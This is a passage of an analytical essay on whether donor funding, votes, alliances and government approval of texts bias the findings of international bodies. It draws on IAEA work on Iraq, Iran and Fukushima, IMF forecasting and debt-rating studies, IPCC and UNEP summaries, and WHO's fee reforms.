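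A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its dues. The United States could therefore withhold more than €200 million before facing any formal penalty. Separate accounts do not protect inspection from such a shortfall, because the regular budget pays both inspectors and accountants. Carlson and Tilemann call the late payments "bullying behaviour", although they do not connect them with any particular finding.

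If separate accounts protect findings, the agency's inspection reports should withstand pressure from large funders, even angry ones. Work that a single government with a stake in the result pays for should be weaker, or at least less trusted. The Iraq and Iran cases test the first prediction, and the review of the water released at Fukushima tests the second.

### Iraq in early 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade, arguing that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's Director General, told the Security Council that three months of inspection had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the agency thought it more likely that they were for rockets.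 It had also concluded that documents the United States had passed on about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. One letter dated 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

Vice President Dick Cheney said on television nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week. American investigators who searched Iraq afterwards concluded that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. The agency had therefore correctly contradicted the government that paid a quarter of its dues on the most important question it faced.

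The United States responded by trying to deny ElBaradei a third term, not by cutting the agency's money. Later in 2003 it supported the first substantial real increase in the regular budget for well over a decade, mostly for inspection. ElBaradei's second term was due to end in 2005. The board of 35 governments that chooses the Director General needs a two-thirds majority, so 12 votes would have been enough to block him.

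*The Washington Post* reported in December 2004 that American officials were searching intercepts of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei*, which quotes the story, officials who had read the intercepts said they showed no evidence of "nefarious conduct". The administration had also tried to persuade the Australian foreign minister, Alexander Downer, to stand for ElBaradei's post, but he declined.

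In public, US spokesmen gave a different reason, a general policy that heads of UN agencies should serve no more than two terms, according to VOA's *US Signals Opposition to Third Term at IAEA for ElBaradei*. The policy did exist, but as a non-binding recommendation from the Geneva Group. Some Western officials also objected that ElBaradei would not say that Iran's violations amounted to non-compliance, a finding that would have sent the matter to the Security Council, as the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* explains.

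By April 2005 the other 34 governments on the board supported ElBaradei, according to Democracy Now!'s *White House Opposes Reappointment of IAEA Chief ElBaradei* (2005). The United States gave up its opposition in June. Pomper, in *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term*, attributes this to the fact that it could not find anyone willing to stand against him, while France, Germany and several developing countries wanted to keep him. JURIST's *US to end campaign to replace UN nuclear chief* (2005) reports that the United States dropped its opposition in exchange for concessions on Iran and proliferation. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that is going to lose can still ask for concessions.

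If there was a bargain, it might have made the agency harder on Iran. The board declared Iran in non-compliance that September, days before the full membership confirmed ElBaradei's third term, as JURIST's *IAEA chief approved for third term* (2005) reported. But governments voted for the declaration, most for their own reasons, so it is weak evidence that he changed anything his inspectors wrote.

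The Iraq case fits the prediction about dues, but there are several other possible explanations. The letters were such poor forgeries that endorsing them would have ruined the agency's reputation. ElBaradei had most of the board behind him, and his inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, because its government was trying to avoid an invasion.

Dues may not have paid for the work, either. The Security Council had made Iraq liable for the cost of its disarmament, and Iraqi oil revenue held by the UN paid for a separate body of inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons. They also did not find the stockpiles the United States described. Both inspectorates reached awkward conclusions in the same months, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than the details of either budget.

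### Iran and the Amano cables

The next Director General, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, seemed to be what the United States had wanted. He won the July 2009 election by 23 votes to 11, the minimum for the two-thirds majority he needed. In late 2010 newspapers published American diplomatic cables from Vienna that WikiLeaks had obtained. In one from October 2009, the American mission reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He added that he would have to make concessions to the developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent. In another cable, Amano thanked the United States for its support, particularly its intervention with Argentina.

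These are among the most damaging documents about any head of an international body, but they are limited as evidence. American diplomats wrote them, and had reason to report that the man they had backed was grateful. Amano was also talking to his largest contributor before he had taken office, when flattery committed him to little. The passages describe an obligation for votes. If Argentina had voted the other way, he would have fallen short, and no amount of American dues could have made up for it.

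His first big report on Iran, in November 2011, appeared to confirm the suspicion. It included a detailed annex, based in large part on intelligence, on work that Iran might have done towards a nuclear weapon. ElBaradei had held similar material for years without publishing it in this form. Critics, including former agency officials, said that Amano had given way to Western governments.

The agency replied that more than ten member states had supplied information and that it had checked this against its own. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activities afterwards, but found no credible sign of activities after 2009. American intelligence had also dated the end of the main effort to 2003. The annex therefore seems to reflect a choice about when to publish rather than an invention for a donor. Amano may have chosen a moment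 that suited the United States, but ElBaradei may equally have held the material back too long.

A better test came in 2017. Iran had agreed in 2015 with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear work, and the agency was checking that it complied. The checks cost about €9 million a year, which the agency at first met entirely from voluntary contributions, without the protection of dues. In October 2017 President Trump refused to certify the deal and accused Iran of many violations. Amano, who had described himself as being in the American court, publicly answered the same day that Iran was implementing its commitments. His inspectors kept reporting this after the United States left the deal in May 2018.

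The American government wanted different things in 2017 than it had in 2009, and it now disagreed with most other members, who still supported the deal. Amano could please the majority by reporting what his inspectors found. The same evidence therefore does little to separate the effect of the budget from that of the board.

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, became Director General after Amano died in 2019. In June 2025 he told the board that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and that he could not assure it that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, according to the IAEA's published statement. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran accused the agency of providing the pretext.

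Grossi's statements that month did not consistently help the countries bombing Iran. He told interviewers that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. After Trump said that American bombs had "obliterated" the main sites, Grossi said Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

Governments have reacted to the agency's later reports according to which side they are on. In June 2026 a majority of the board passed a resolution praising the "professional, independent and impartial" work of the agency and its Director General, Rafael Grossi (IAEA, 2026). Russia, China and Iran jointly stated that Grossi's report was legally invalid. *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (Ulyanov, 2026) repeated this position for Russia. This objection is mainly about whether the UN resolutions behind the report are still in force, so it would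 apply however accurate the report was.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and Iran called the decision political (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

The two largest payers therefore want opposite things from the agency's reports on Iran, and both have been holding back dues. Punishment for these reports probably doesn't explain why both are paying late, since the United States has voted for the resolutions based on them. Their disagreement may protect inspectors a little, because softening a finding to please one would anger the other, but inspectors have no such protection where the two agree.

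Grossi also faced pressures unrelated to dues. In 2026 he was running for UN Secretary-General, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. Russia pays about 2% of the agency's dues and could have blocked him as easily as the United States. The agency also has much less information than it did, because it has had no access to Iran's key sites since June 2025, according to AFP's *IAEA head urges Iran to reengage as western powers seek UN referral* (2026). When inspectors cannot get in, the agency's reports depend more on satellite pictures and on what governments choose to share. The agency had received the forged Niger letters from a government.

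### Donors who did not get the finding they wanted

The agency's work in Ukraine is a useful comparison because voluntary contributions fund much of it and most of the donors support Ukraine. Staff have been living at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022, and the agency has published more than 360 updates on conditions there. Contributions for Ukraine fell by €23.2 million in 2024, according to the agency's financial statements, and Grossi told the board in September 2025 that the programme still needed €22 million (IAEA, 2025).

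Shells and drones have hit the plant repeatedly, and Ukraine and Russia blame each other. The agency describes the damage but has generally declined to say who fired. Ukraine and several of its allies wanted a plainer answer. Their funding evidently did not get them one, most likely because the agency's staff can reach the plant only with Russia's consent.

### The water at Fukushima

In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The water that cools the melted fuel becomes radioactive, as does groundwater that leaks in. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), filters and stores this water. The filters remove most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen that is part of the water itself. By 2021 about 1,000 tanks held more than a million tonnes of the water. In April that year the Japanese government decided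 to dilute it and release it into the sea over several decades, and asked the IAEA to review the plan.

Japan was therefore both the client and the country under review, as Nigeria had been in Ogoniland. Japan also pays dues and makes voluntary contributions to the agency. The main tables in the agency's budget do not list the review separately, so it is hard to say how much of the cost Japan paid. For a test of donor influence, it is safest to assume that Japan paid most of it.

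The agency set up a task force of its own staff and 11 outside experts, each from a different country. The experts came from countries whose governments were Japan's sharpest critics as well as from friendly ones, and included members from China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. The task force visited Japan five times, questioned TEPCO and the Japanese regulator, and compared their plans with the agency's safety standards.

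The IAEA checked TEPCO's measurements by sending samples of treated water to its own laboratories and to national ones in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States, each of which measured them separately. In May 2023 the agency reported that TEPCO's figures were accurate and that no laboratory had found significant amounts of any radioactive substance that TEPCO had missed. The sampling was the weak point. TEPCO supplied the water from selected tanks while agency staff watched, and most of the stored water still needed more filtering before release.

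The final report, in July 2023, found that the plan was consistent with international standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. TEPCO would dilute the water until it contained less than 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of tritium per litre, about a seventh of WHO's guideline for drinking water. The estimated dose to people who fish nearby and eat a lot of seafood was less than a ten-thousandth of a millisievert a year, and the international limit for the public is one millisievert a year.

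The task force did not judge whether Japan should release the water. The agency's standards require a government to justify such a practice by showing that its benefits outweigh its harms. But Japan asked for the review after making its decision, so the agency left the justification out. Grossi wrote that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of the policy. A reviewer who started earlier could have asked whether Japan should store the water for longer or use it to make concrete, as some independent scientists advised. Japan influenced the review most clearly by deciding what to ask and when, which it could have done without paying anything.

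The accusation of bribery came from a South Korean online outlet, which in June 2023 published what it presented as a leaked Japanese record of a payment of more than €1 million to the agency in return for a favourable report. Japan's foreign ministry called the story groundless, Grossi also rejected it, and the document has never been authenticated. Chinese state media repeated the claim. In Seoul, opposition politicians told Grossi in person that the report had favoured Japan from the start, while the South Korean government at the time accepted its conclusions.

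China's more serious complaint was about procedure. Its foreign ministry said that the report did not fully reflect the experts' views. The Chinese member of the task force told a state newspaper that the agency had published in haste and had used the experts' advice only for reference. Grossi acknowledged in an interview that one or two experts might have had concerns, but stood by the science. Because the agency wrote the report and took responsibility for it, the experts did not sign it jointly or publish dissents, so outsiders could not tell how deep the disagreement went.

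Several facts count against the claim that Japan bought the result. China's dues in 2023 were nearly twice Japan's, so if payments decided conclusions, China would have had more influence over this one. A South Korean laboratory had tested the same water, and its results agreed with those of the other laboratories. Measurements since the releases began in August 2023 have also stayed well below the limits. A bribe could hardly have changed the tritium readings of laboratories in four countries, even if it might have changed the wording of a report. The agency is also suspected of bias for a reason unrelated to Japan, because its founding statute requires it to promote nuclear energy, which suffers if the industry cannot get rid of its waste water.

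Fukushima gives mixed evidence on whether separate accounts work. The technical findings do not seem to have been weaker because Japan was the client, but the review was narrower than it might have been, and many people did not trust it. Polls in the summer of 2023 found that nearly four in five South Koreans were worried about the water. Japanese money may have been a concern for some of them, but TEPCO also had a record of concealing problems, and distrust of Japan in South Korea and China long predates the plant.

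China banned Japanese seafood on the day the releases began. In September 2024 it reached an agreement with Japan that let Chinese experts, among others, take their own samples under the agency's supervision. China announced that the results were normal and in June 2025 lifted the ban for most of Japan. In November 2025, although the water had not changed, it stopped the imports again during a quarrel over a remark by the Japanese prime minister about Taiwan.

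## Votes, alliances and government approval of the text

The governments that pay most of the IAEA's dues also vote on its board, help to choose its Director General and have allies that do the same. The largest contributors to international bodies tend to be their most powerful members. Staff who treat one of them leniently may be influenced by its money, its votes or its allies, and the published finding would look the same in each case.

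At the IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, each member pays in a quota that largely sets its share of the votes. The quota depends mainly on the size of the member's economy. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, put the American share of the votes at about 17%, enough to block any decision that needs an 85% majority. A government cannot cancel its quota from one year to the next as it can a voluntary contribution, so staff who favour a large member are more likely to be influenced by its votes than by a threat to stop paying.

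The IMF is still useful for studying bias because outsiders can check much of what it publishes. They can compare an economic forecast with what happened a year later and recalculate some of its risk ratings from a published formula. Most warnings about disease or radiation allow neither check.

### Inflation forecasts before elections

The IMF forecasts growth and inflation for nearly every country twice a year. Its staff start with an economic model and then adjust the results using their judgement, partly after talking to the government concerned. Governments like optimistic forecasts, particularly before elections.

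Dreher and colleagues took the IMF's autumn forecasts for the following year, for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005, and subtracted the actual outcomes. They measured a country's closeness to the United States by how often the two voted the same way in the UN General Assembly, counting an abstention as half an agreement. They also recorded how much of each year fell in the twelve months before a national election.

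In the more cautious of the two estimates, a year that fell entirely before an election changed the error in the inflation forecast by 5.8 − 11.1 × *V* percentage points, where *V* is the share of votes in which the country agreed with the United States. This raised the forecast by about 3 points for a country that agreed a quarter of the time, and by about a quarter of a point for one that agreed half the time. An election lowered the forecast only for countries that agreed more than 52% of the time, and most of the countries the researchers list as examples agreed less often. The effect of elections therefore looks more like pessimism about non-allies than a favour to allies.

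The estimate fits Kenya well. The IMF forecast 5% inflation there for 2002, an election year, and the actual rate was 2%. The statistical model attributes 2.7 points of that error to Kenya's voting record and the election. It accounts for only 0.4 of the 34.6 points by which the IMF overestimated Argentina's inflation in 2003. The Argentine currency had collapsed not long before, so staff could have made that error without any political influence.

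The results for growth are less reliable. If a country's agreement with the United States rose from 20% to 50%, one estimate implies that the IMF would overstate its growth by an extra 0.7 percentage points. The other implies more than 6 points, an error too large to go unnoticed. When the researchers left out countries that investors considered risky, one of their methods reversed the result, with countries aligned with the United States receiving more pessimistic growth forecasts.

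Some of the other patterns are unrelated to alliances. Countries with fixed exchange rates got lower inflation forecasts, perhaps because a high forecast could start a run on the currency, or because staff had too much faith in fixed rates. Countries that owed the IMF a large share of its outstanding loans also got lower inflation forecasts in one of the estimates. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", where a lender avoids making its own loans look bad. A body may therefore have a financial reason to soften findings about countries that owe it money, even those that contribute very little.

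The researchers could not tell whether anyone had deliberately adjusted a particular forecast, though people inside the IMF told them that adjustments happen. They were cautious about reform because powerful governments may support the IMF only because they can sometimes use it, and the alternative may be to have no such institution.

### Overriding a debt rating

Staff of the IMF and the World Bank jointly rate how likely poor countries are to have trouble repaying their debts, following a procedure they have shared since 2005. The ratings influence whether the World Bank offers a country grants or loans, and private lenders pay attention to them too.

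Staff first judge whether a country's capacity to carry debt is weak, medium or strong, and each group has its own limits. The limit on external debt is 30% of national income for countries with weak capacity, 40% for medium and 55% for strong (IMF, 2026). Four other limits cover total public debt and the burden of debt relative to exports and government revenue. When comparing debt with income, staff use its present value, which is what the future repayments are worth today, so a cheap long-term loan counts for less than an expensive one of the same size.

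Staff then forecast each measure over ten years. The rating is low risk if the country stays under every limit, even in simulated crises. It is moderate if the country exceeds a limit only in a simulated crisis, and high if it does so in the ordinary forecast. A fourth rating covers countries already in distress. Staff may override the result if they think the formula leaves something out.

This procedure shows researchers roughly what the staff would have reported without using any discretion. Lang and Presbitero (2018), in *Room for discretion?*, used an internal dataset of all 377 such analyses from December 2006 to January 2015 to find cases where the official rating differed from the one the formula produced. Countries politically aligned with the main shareholders were more likely to get a better rating than the formula gave them, especially in election years and where the formula's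 answer was not clear-cut. With a limit of 30%, for example, staff can defend an override more easily for a country with external debt of 31% than for one at 60%.

Many overrides are justified. Staff may know, for example, that a country is about to start exporting gas. But justified overrides would explain the pattern only if allies of large shareholders deserve leniency more often than other countries do. This is possible, because if the United States is likely to rescue an ally that runs out of money, that ally is less likely to default and a lower risk rating is correct.

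Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim (2026), in *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis*, extended the work to 1,013 analyses of 78 low-income countries between 2005 and 2024. They used UN votes to place each country on a scale, then estimated its odds of a worse rating, controlling for debt, growth, reserves and several other economic measures. Each extra unit of distance from the United States multiplied those odds by about 1.8. For a country with a 40% chance of landing in the two worst categories, one more unit of distance from the United States would raise that chance to about 55%, while one more unit from China would lower it to about 25%.

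These two results are not fully independent, because China and the United States are far apart on the scale and a country that moves away from one usually moves towards the other. The researchers tested the two distances separately, so they may largely have measured the same thing twice.

The results for aid were similar. A doubling of American aid was associated with about 15% lower odds of a worse rating, and a doubling of Chinese aid with about 3% higher odds. But American aid is mostly grants, while much of China's official finance is loans, which must be repaid. The slightly worse ratings that accompany Chinese loans may therefore be accurate.

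Unlike Lang and Presbitero, Cheng and colleagues also did not recalculate the formula's rating. They controlled for external debt as a share of national income, but at face value, so cheap and expensive loans counted the same. Taken literally, their estimates imply that one unit of distance from the United States worsens a rating as much as an extra 60 percentage points of debt relative to national income. That seems far too much, most likely because their measure of debt is a poor guide to the limits that the staff apply.

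The researchers also checked whether the forecasts behind the ratings had the same bias. Economic growth forecasts showed no consistent bias. Debt forecasts were too optimistic by roughly 12 points of national income for each unit of distance from China, in two of three ways of calculating the error. Only one of six estimates of the link between debt forecasts and closeness to the United States passed even a loose statistical test.

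The researchers then looked at what happened after 2010, when the IMF's members approved a quota change that raised China's share of the votes by 2.3 percentage points and cut the United States' share by 0.24. They reasoned that if shareholders' power had caused the bias, the bias should shrink. The tone of the summaries, which a language model had classified as positive, neutral or negative, did change as they expected. Countries distant from the United States had received more negative summaries before 2010, and that link was more than four-fifths weaker afterwards.

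The evidence on the ratings themselves is much weaker than Cheng and colleagues suggest. The link with American aid shrank by about a sixth, and none of the four changes they tested was clearly different from zero. The US Congress took five years to approve the new quotas, which did not take effect until January 2016, so the votes had not yet changed when the researchers' second period began. When they did change, the United States lost about a quarter of a percentage point from a voting share of about 17 percent. Because a quota sets both a member's payment and its votes, even a clear result would not have separated the effect of one from the other.

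### Why staff might lean towards a shareholder

Cheng and colleagues tested three explanations for the pattern. If the American government were pressing staff directly, temporary members of the UN Security Council should have received better ratings, since the United States wants their votes, but the researchers found no such effect. If staff were factoring in possible American bailouts, ratings of allies should have become less generous in US presidential election years, when bailouts of foreign governments are unpopular, but they did not.

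The remaining explanation was that staff absorb the preferences of the main shareholders and write accordingly, without anyone asking. This is plausible and resembles what happened when World Bank staff altered China's score in *Doing Business*. But the researchers reached it mainly by elimination, and the election test was weak because ratings cover ten years and one election year hardly affects the chance of a rescue over that period. Their positive evidence, that countries on the World Bank's board get better ratings, was not statistically reliable.

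The Security Council result is surprising given the research on loans. Lang (2018) found that between 1960 and 2015, temporary members that always voted with the United States on the Council received IMF loans roughly 50% larger than other countries. Members that always voted with Britain, France, China or Russia got no reliable increase. Perhaps a government with a valuable vote asks for a loan instead of a more favorable report.

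Lang's explanation also raises a problem for measuring alliances by UN votes. It holds that the American government could openly give aid to its friends, but used the IMF to pay unfriendly countries because voters would dislike seeing it pay them directly. On this account the largest favours went to countries that did not usually side with the United States, so a study that looked only for favours to allies would miss them.

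Some of the bias may come from staff rather than member governments. Bocconi University, describing research on international organisations, reports that individual staff members' ideological views sometimes affect decisions. An economist who distrusts state-led development could mark down a country close to China without considering the Fund's shareholders.

### How an alliance can look like a payment

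Poor countries with debt ratings are rarely donors, so the debt studies cannot be used to test whether payments buy leniency. A body that rated its own donors would allow such a test, but alliances would pose the same difficulty. Suppose an invented body rates how well 80 governments control mercury. A formula produces each rating, and the staff may raise it. Half of the governments are large donors, and half are allies of the body's most powerful member. The table shows how often the staff raised a rating.

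| Group of governments | Number | Ratings raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large donors, allied | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Large donors, not allied | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Small donors, allied | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Small donors, not allied | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| All large donors | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| All small donors | 40 | 7 | 18% |

The bottom two rows show that large donors were nearly twice as likely to get a better rating, but only because three-quarters of them were allies. Allies got a better rating 40% of the time and other governments 10% of the time, however much they paid. Alliance is a confounder, meaning it is linked to both the suspected cause (donations) and the result (ratings).

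Comparing allies only with allies can hide a real effect of money if governments became allies of the powerful member partly by paying for programmes it liked, and the alliance then brought them better ratings. The table does not show whether the payments or the alliance came first, so a researcher would need other evidence to rule this out.

If every large donor has an alliance, the second row is empty and no calculation can separate the two explanations. Real bodies often come close to this. Most of the large voluntary donors to UN agencies have been rich democracies that vote together, sit on the same boards and belong to the same groups, so the few exceptions, such as the Gulf states, strongly affect the results of any analysis.

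### The tone of annual reports

Researchers have also looked for donor influence in how agencies describe themselves and their work. The UN agency for Palestine refugees, UNRWA, is a good subject because it relies almost entirely on voluntary contributions and has published annual reports since the early 1950s. In *Accountability and Affective Styles in Administrative Reporting*, Goetz, Patz and Thorvaldsdottir (2021) counted the words that a dictionary classes as positive or negative in 1.47 million words of these reports, from 1951 to 2020. They also interviewed UNRWA officials and diplomats.

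Goetz and colleagues found that UNRWA's language became more emotional as the groups it answered to grew more varied. Much of the change was towards alarm rather than the self-praise one might expect from an agency with many donors. The researchers suggest that agencies sometimes use negative language to make donors acknowledge the difficulties the agencies face.

Dependence on donations may therefore lead an agency to make a problem sound worse, at least when donors pay to relieve the problem and nobody important is to blame. A donor that pays for food parcels is not offended to read that people are hungry, but it may be offended to read that its ally's blockade caused the hunger. An agency can describe the scale of the suffering in alarming terms and be vague about who caused it in the same paragraph, and counting emotional words will not reveal the vagueness. Ban Ki-moon made a similar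 distinction over Yemen when he kept the figures for dead children but took the coalition off the list.

A simpler weakness of word counts is that a report on a year of war contains more negative words than a report on a quiet year, even if both are accurate. To find bias in the tone, researchers would need an independent measure of how bad each year had been, such as casualty figures from a source that doesn't need to raise money. They would also need to check whether the tone changed when a donor arrived or left. The United States, long UNRWA's largest donor, stopped funding it in 2018, which offers a possible test, although the agency was also in a public quarrel with the American government at the time.

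### Approving the summary line by line

Governments can change a finding without money or an alliance if they have the right to approve the text. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for its 195 member governments. Volunteer scientists write its long reports, which governments accept without discussing each sentence. The procedure is much stricter for the summary for policymakers, the short version that ministers and journalists read.

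Delegates meet for about a week, often into the night, while each sentence appears on a screen and any delegation can object to it. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters are in the room and can reject wording that contradicts those chapters, but they cannot insist on a sentence that governments refuse to approve. Delegates normally move on only when nobody objects, so a small state can hold up a sentence just as a large one can.

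At the Berlin meeting in April 2014, graphs were cut from the scientists' draft summary on how to limit emissions after several governments objected, although the full report kept the same analysis. The graphs grouped countries by income and showed how much of the recent growth in emissions had come from upper-middle-income countries such as China. The governments objected partly because the climate treaty then divided countries into lists drawn up in 1992, and a new grouping might weaken their position in the negotiations.

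The section on international agreements lost even more. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to lead that chapter, wrote publicly that governments had removed about three-quarters of the text before they would approve it. In his view, delegates who also negotiated climate treaties had a conflict of interest, because they would not accept any sentence that might be awkward in those talks.

Funding is a poor explanation for what happened in Berlin. The middle-income countries with the most reason to object to the income groups contributed little to the panel's small budget, most of which came from rich governments. The objectors had the right to withhold consent regardless of how much they contributed.

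Whether such a cut counts as softening is arguable, since the rules gave governments the power to make it. But the public version became vaguer although the evidence had not changed. Outsiders can at least see the change, because the panel publishes drafts of its reports and the reviewers' comments, the full chapters remain available, and independent reporters attend the sessions and record many of the objections.

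Government approval also has benefits that a comparison of drafts will not show. Governments that have agreed to every sentence find it harder to dismiss the summary later, and a delegate's objection sometimes exposes a sentence that really is unclear. Scientists who tolerate the procedure accept a narrower text in return for governments' public agreement to it. The UN's new panel on AI also had to settle how much say governments should have over its text.

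UNEP published its seventh *Global Environment Outlook* in December 2025 without a summary for policymakers. According to e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report*, which relays a *New York Times* story, 287 scientists from 82 countries worked on the report. The United States, which had missed earlier meetings, opposed the conclusions, as did Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The scientists would not change their findings, so there was no consensus. SDG News calls this the first such failure since the series began in 1997, and says that the blocked text called for a move away from fossil fuels, more clean energy and less plastic.

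UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook* lists eleven national governments as funders, including those of Germany, China and the United Kingdom, along with the European Union and several other organisations. The four governments that led the opposition are not listed, though UNEP also used its core money for the report, and some of that could have come from them. Even so, countries that had paid little or nothing for the report could keep its funders from securing an approved summary.

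The report did not become milder, but it lost official standing. UNEP produced an executive summary that governments had not approved. At the UN Environment Assembly that month, delegates could not agree how to refer to the report and left it out of the decision on UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), though the ministers' joint declaration welcomed its launch. An interviewee in the Centre for Development and Environment's *We need stronger international cooperation, not less* said it was becoming harder for such reports to have an impact because the agendas had become so politicised.

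The scientists in Berlin gave up part of their text and kept government approval, while those who worked on the *Global Environment Outlook* lost approval but kept their text. If governments know that authors will accept almost any cut to get a summary approved, they have reason to demand more, as donors do when a body always gives in to threats. But refusing cuts will not deter an objecting government that is happy to have no summary at all, as the opponents of the UNEP text may have been.

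### What a test of money would need

To show that money softens findings, a researcher needs a case in which a member's contributions change but its votes, allies and rights over the text do not. It also helps to have some record of what the finding would otherwise have been. Few studies have both.

A formula with recorded overrides provides that record. Lang and Presbitero's method would work for any body that scores its members, if someone could recalculate the scores and knew what each member had paid. Outsiders would have serious difficulty using it, because the data came from inside the institutions. The IMF's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) proposes a new version of the debt framework, in which mechanical signals lead to staff judgement and then to a final rating. If the IMF and the World Bank published the mechanical result beside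 the final rating, with a reason for every difference, outsiders could repeat the test each year.

Bias can also enter through the assumptions staff make, not only through overrides. Suppose a country with a weak capacity for debt has external debt of 29% of national income, against a limit of 30%, and its debt grows by 5% a year. If staff expect national income to grow by 6% a year, the ratio falls to 27.7% after five years and stays under the limit. If they expect 3%, it rises to 31.9% and exceeds the limit. Changing one assumption can therefore change the rating from high risk to moderate or low without any recorded override. A thorough test would also have to examine the inputs, which is where the *Doing Business* staff made their changes.

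For bodies that write in prose, comparing drafts with final texts is a better way to study government influence. Researchers can list every change, which government asked for it, whether the request had a scientific reason and how much that government contributed to the body's budget. The IPCC's records make much of this possible. The comparison still misses self-censorship. It also needs judges who do not know which government asked for each change, because anyone who already suspects Saudi Arabia or the United States is likely to judge that country's objections less scientific than Norway's.

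A sudden change in who pays is the best way to separate the effect of money from that of votes, provided the change is unrelated to the findings. Suppose a fall in the oil price forces several oil-exporting members of the invented mercury body to suspend their gifts for some years, while they keep their seats, votes and allies. Staff raised 30% of these members' ratings before the fall and 18% after it. Staff may have become stricter with everybody, so the researcher also looks at similar members that kept paying, whose share of raised ratings fell from 25% to 21%. The share fell by 12 percentage points for the oil exporters and 4 for the others, so the best estimate of the effect of the lost money is 8 points.

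That estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if the oil price had held up. An oil crash might also force exporters to neglect their mercury controls, but the formula should account for this, since the test counts only ratings that staff raised above the formula's result. The exporters might also lose some of their wider influence, which the formula cannot account for. Staff who expect the money to return in two years may also continue to treat the exporters favorably.

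The American departure from WHO, though much larger, is a worse test because the United States stopped paying, gave up its vote and withdrew its experts at about the same time. If WHO's reports became blunter about American health policy, nobody could tell which of these losses had freed the staff to write more plainly, and some readers would suspect resentment instead.

Comparing two bodies can help separate the effect of money from that of alliances where nothing has changed suddenly. Suppose two organisations assess the same governments from much the same evidence, and a country gives generously to only one of them. Its money should lead to more favourable findings only at that organisation, while an alliance should do so at both. The bodies would need similar voting rules, and researchers would need to check that the country had not chosen to fund the one that already assessed it more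 favourably.

A well-designed study may still have too few cases. In the invented table, only ten large donors were not allies, and the staff raised the rating of one. Raising one more would have doubled the share from 10% to 20%. To tell a 10% rate reliably from a 20% one, a researcher needs about 200 cases in each group, but the United Nations has only 193 members. Using ratings from many years adds cases, but staff often start from last year's rating, so ten years of ratings for one country provide much less information than one year of ratings for ten countries. A study that finds no effect of money may therefore have been too small to detect one.

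## Funding rules meant to protect findings

Researchers may never have enough cases to measure how much funding softens findings, but the people who run international bodies still have to decide which money to accept and on what terms. They have tried several kinds of rules, each of which blocks a form of influence, such as a donor choosing the question or a company paying for a standard. These rules don't get inspectors into a closed country or stop a government from objecting to a sentence in a summary.

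### Raising the fees

WHO's members agreed in May 2022 to gradually raise their assessed contributions, or membership fees, to half of the base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. A working group of member states proposed the target (PAHO, *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*, 2022). Fees had covered 16% of the approved budget in 2020–21. Members raised them by 20% for 2024–25 and by another 20% for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025).

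Fees mainly protect the choice of what to study. Members decide together how to spend them, and the Director-General can move them to subjects that donors neglect, so a team can estimate how many people have diabetes without first finding a sponsor. Fees also slightly discourage governments from threatening to withhold money, because a member that stops paying publicly breaks an obligation and can eventually lose its vote. Fees do not help investigators gain access to places such as Wuhan.

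Nobody objected when members decided on the 2025 increase in WHO membership fees, although many were short of money themselves. Germany's delegate called the increase the best vaccination against WHO's "dependency on a very few donors", as Anderson reported in *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (2025).

Anderson puts dues at 40% of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27, which looks too high. Before the United States announced its departure, WHO expected $1,148 million in dues for 2024–25. The 20% increase would raise that to $1,378 million, about a third of the new budget. Without the American share of 22%, about $1,075 million is left, or about a quarter. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* puts the extra income from the increase at $90 million a year, which fits the lower total.

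The one-quarter share overstates the plan's progress, because the same dues would have covered only a fifth of the $5.3 billion base budget that WHO first proposed. A body can move closer to its target share of funding from dues simply by losing other income.

WHO members would now have to raise their fees by about 40% in each of the next two budgets to cover half of a $4.2 billion base budget by 2030–31. If the United States had stayed, two rises of about 23% would have been enough, only slightly more than members have already accepted twice. Fees at the target would cover only about a third of the $6.2 billion that WHO hopes to spend in total, because the base budget leaves out polio and emergencies.

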